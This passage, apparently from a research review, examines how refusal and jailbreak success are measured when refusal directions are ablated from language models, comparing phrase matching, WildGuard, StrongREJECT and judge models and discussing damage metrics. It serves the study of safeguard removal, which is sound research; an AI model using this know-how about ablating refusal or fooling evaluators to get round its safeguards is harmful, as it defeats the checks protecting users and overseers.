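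Checking only the start of a reply is even less reliable. In Winninger's *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Gemma 2 2B responded to an adversarial suffix by announcing a tutorial and then refusing to write it. Qwen3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, and the first thousand tokens may not show which it will do. If an experimenter cut such a reply off at 512 tokens, phrase matching could count the unfinished reasoning as compliance.

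*WildGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier that labels refusal separately from the harmfulness of the prompt and the reply. Joad and colleagues compared this classifier and phrase matching with human labels on replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Three of the researchers labelled every reply, and all three agreed on 401. WildGuard matched their label on 96.3% of these replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for phrase matching.

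The comparison leaves out the 49 hardest replies. When the team used the majority label for all 450, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. The two percentages imply that it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed replies. In one of these, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice but offered general information. WildGuard labeled this a refusal, while the annotators disagreed. If partial ablation produces many replies like this, WildGuard may overstate how much refusal remains.

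### Judges of harmful content

StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, measures how useful a reply would be to someone with a harmful goal. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

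Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625. Refusals score 0, as do incoherent replies with no specific or convincing information.

Requiring an average of 0.5 on this score is much stricter than requiring that half of the replies answer the request, because an answer can score below 1. If the 45 answers in the example scored 0.6 on average and all other replies scored 0, the overall average would be 0.27.

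To test the evaluators, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models, most of them produced using 17 jailbreak methods. They rescaled the median rating for each reply to run from 0 to 1.

| Evaluator | Average score minus human score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
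| StrongREJECT with a judge model | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The moderation filter's average error was moderate only because most of the replies were of little use to an attacker. On replies that people rated above zero, its error was 0.76. Phrase matching overstated success by almost half of the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people (rank correlation −0.39). Such a measure could also rank interventions with one, three and five directions in the wrong order.

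Phrase matching did much better in the XSTest comparison, where people judged only whether a reply was a refusal. Souly and colleagues asked how far the jailbreak had succeeded, and many jailbroken replies avoid a refusal without giving useful information. Replies after ablation can do the same, so the 90% agreement on XSTest is weak support for using phrase matching to measure compliance.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On 330 replies without explicit refusals, StrongREJECT matched 93.0% and the JailbreakBench judge 85.5%. But people labelled only 73 of those 330 replies successful, so an evaluator that labelled every reply unsuccessful would have matched 77.9%.

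Mu's precision and F1 figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge recognised 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly accepted 30 of the 257 failures. If its error rates stayed the same in an ablation experiment, a true compliance rate of p would give

measured rate ≈ 0.75p + 0.12(1 − p)

The judge would then score a true rate of 50% as about 44%, which falls below a 50% threshold. It would also shrink the difference in measured rates between any two numbers of directions by about a third.

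The judge's error rates could change as the experimenter removes more directions. If larger ablations produce more vague replies and the judge counts some of them as compliance, the measured compliance rate can rise without any increase in useful answers. A researcher could check for this by having people label a sample of replies for each number of directions removed.

### Judges that reject incoherent text

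Wang and colleagues' coherence-weighted score comes from a judge that labels each reply "Yes" if it is a refusal, "No" if it is coherent and not a refusal, and "Invalid" if the generation failed. Replies are invalid if they are mostly unreadable or severely repetitive, which means repeating the same phrase or sentence at least four times or falling into an extended loop. Being wrong, incomplete or unhelpful doesn't by itself make a reply invalid, so evasive answers can count as successes.

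The instructions are also inconsistent about fluent replies that ignore the question. They first list "no meaningful answer" as a reason for "Invalid", but later restrict that label to severe repetition or substantial incoherence, so a fluent but irrelevant reply could count as either a failure or a success. Wang and colleagues don't report how well this judge agrees with human labels, so the size of these errors is unknown.

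### A lenient and a strict judge

Winninger scored the same replies with two judges, Mistral NeMo and the stricter Gemini 2.5 Flash. He adapted the instructions to each judge using a small set of labelled examples and checked samples by hand. The two judges agreed on 84% of the replies. He found neither meaningfully better, so he used both and reported a "min-max judge score".

He plots the two judges' results as separate bars for zero, one, three and five directions, but his table combines them into one rate with an uncertainty. He doesn't say whether that uncertainty includes the difference between the judges.

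The two judges agreed on 84% of replies, so switching judges could change his compliance rates by at most 16 percentage points. Suppose each rate in the table is the midpoint between the two judges' rates, so that neither judge is more than 8 points away from it. In Qwen3 8B, ablating one direction gave 20%, which would fail a 50% threshold with either judge, and ablating three gave 62%, which would pass with either. In Qwen3 4B, ablating one direction gave 52%, which could pass with the lenient judge and fail with the strict one.

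This calculation assumes 84% agreement in every condition. The judges probably agreed more often on the unedited models, which refused almost everything, and less often on some of the edited ones. If so, the gap could be wider in the conditions where the number of directions matters. Measuring agreement separately for each model and number of directions would show how much the threshold depends on the judge.

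Winninger writes that "the main problem with our study is measurement". He notes that changing a judge's instructions can change its scores, and that even people find some replies hard to score. In one example, Llama-3.2 1B agreed to help with a bank hack but wrote a useless script full of placeholders. He argues that this reply is a success if the study measures refusal but a failure if it measures safety, and he found no consensus in earlier work. He considers results extremely hard to compare across papers because many use simple heuristics.

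### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

A yes-or-no score treats a partial answer as either a refusal or full compliance. Suppose ablating one direction turns 60 of 100 refusals into partial help, and ablating a second as well turns those 60 replies into full answers. If partial help counts as compliance, the success rate is 60% after each step, so the second direction seems unnecessary. If it counts as refusal, the rate is 0% after the first step and 60% after the second, so the first direction seems to do nothing by itself. Scoring refusals as 0, partial help as 0.5 and full answers as 1 gives averages of 0.3 and 0.6, which show the effect of both steps.

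The reason a model gives for refusing can change too, even if the refusal rate doesn't. Joad and colleagues took the 32 safety-related prompts used to compute one refusal direction and had a language model rewrite them as requests beyond a model's capabilities, while keeping their topics. They computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and added it to Gemma 2 9B's activations on 50 harmful requests. The model still refused nearly all of them, but the number of refusals citing its capabilities or its nature as an AI rose from 6 to 26.

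The other five rewritings had weaker results. Three, which turned other kinds of request into safety-related ones, raised the number of safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the remaining two had no clear effect. The first result shows that a direction can change the reason for a refusal, but the method doesn't work reliably.

Scoring how a model refuses, as well as whether it does, could reveal more dimensions. One direction may be enough to control whether the model refuses, but another might make it apologise instead of lecturing the user, or ask a question instead of declining outright. Researchers interested only in whether harmful requests succeed can reasonably ignore these extra dimensions, but those studying how the model represents refusal would miss them with a yes-or-no score.

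### Measuring damage

Removing more directions can lower the refusal rate by breaking the model, and ablating random directions tests only part of this risk.

Scoring responses for harmful content avoids counting nonsense as compliance, but it can count a damaged model's poor answers as refusals. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to reduce a model's capabilities as well as its refusals. If ablation does the same, measured compliance could stop rising after three directions are ablated because ablating a fourth damages the model, even if the fourth also contributes to refusal. Researchers therefore have to report damage and remaining refusal separately.

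General-knowledge tests check whether the model can still answer ordinary questions. After Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 51.7% to 51.8% in Gemma 7B and fell from 74.9% to 73.5% in Yi 34B. They ran these tests without the chat template, so the results may not show how the models behave in conversation. They describe all their measures of coherence as flawed in some way.

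TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so the fall in accuracy may come partly from the loss of refusal rather than from general damage to the model.

Winninger let the edited models reason in full during MMLU, because a model's average prediction error on text may not show whether long reasoning still works. Qwen3 8B kept its score after the ablations, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for its higher compliance rate. Qwen3 14B's score fell, and he couldn't explain why. Since that model still complied with few harmful prompts, the edits seem to have done some damage without controlling refusal.

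Comparing a model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts with and without ablation can reveal side effects. Arditi and colleagues used this test when choosing a direction, and rejected directions with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 or more. Suppose ablation lowers one token's probability from 90% to 72% and scales up all the others by the same factor. The divergence, measured from the original predictions, is about 0.098, so a direction with this average effect would just pass. The test covers only the first token of the reply, so it can miss damage that appears later.

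A cutoff for damage can change the estimated number of directions even if the compliance threshold stays at 50%. In this invented example, the experimenter has three interventions to choose from:

| Intervention | Compliance rate | Divergence on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate direction A | 60% | 0.15 |
| Ablate direction B | 45% | 0.04 |
| Ablate directions B and C | 58% | 0.09 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, direction A passes and one direction is enough. With a cutoff of 0.1, A fails because of its side effects, and the experimenter needs B and C. With a cutoff of 0.05, none of the three interventions controls refusal with acceptable side effects.
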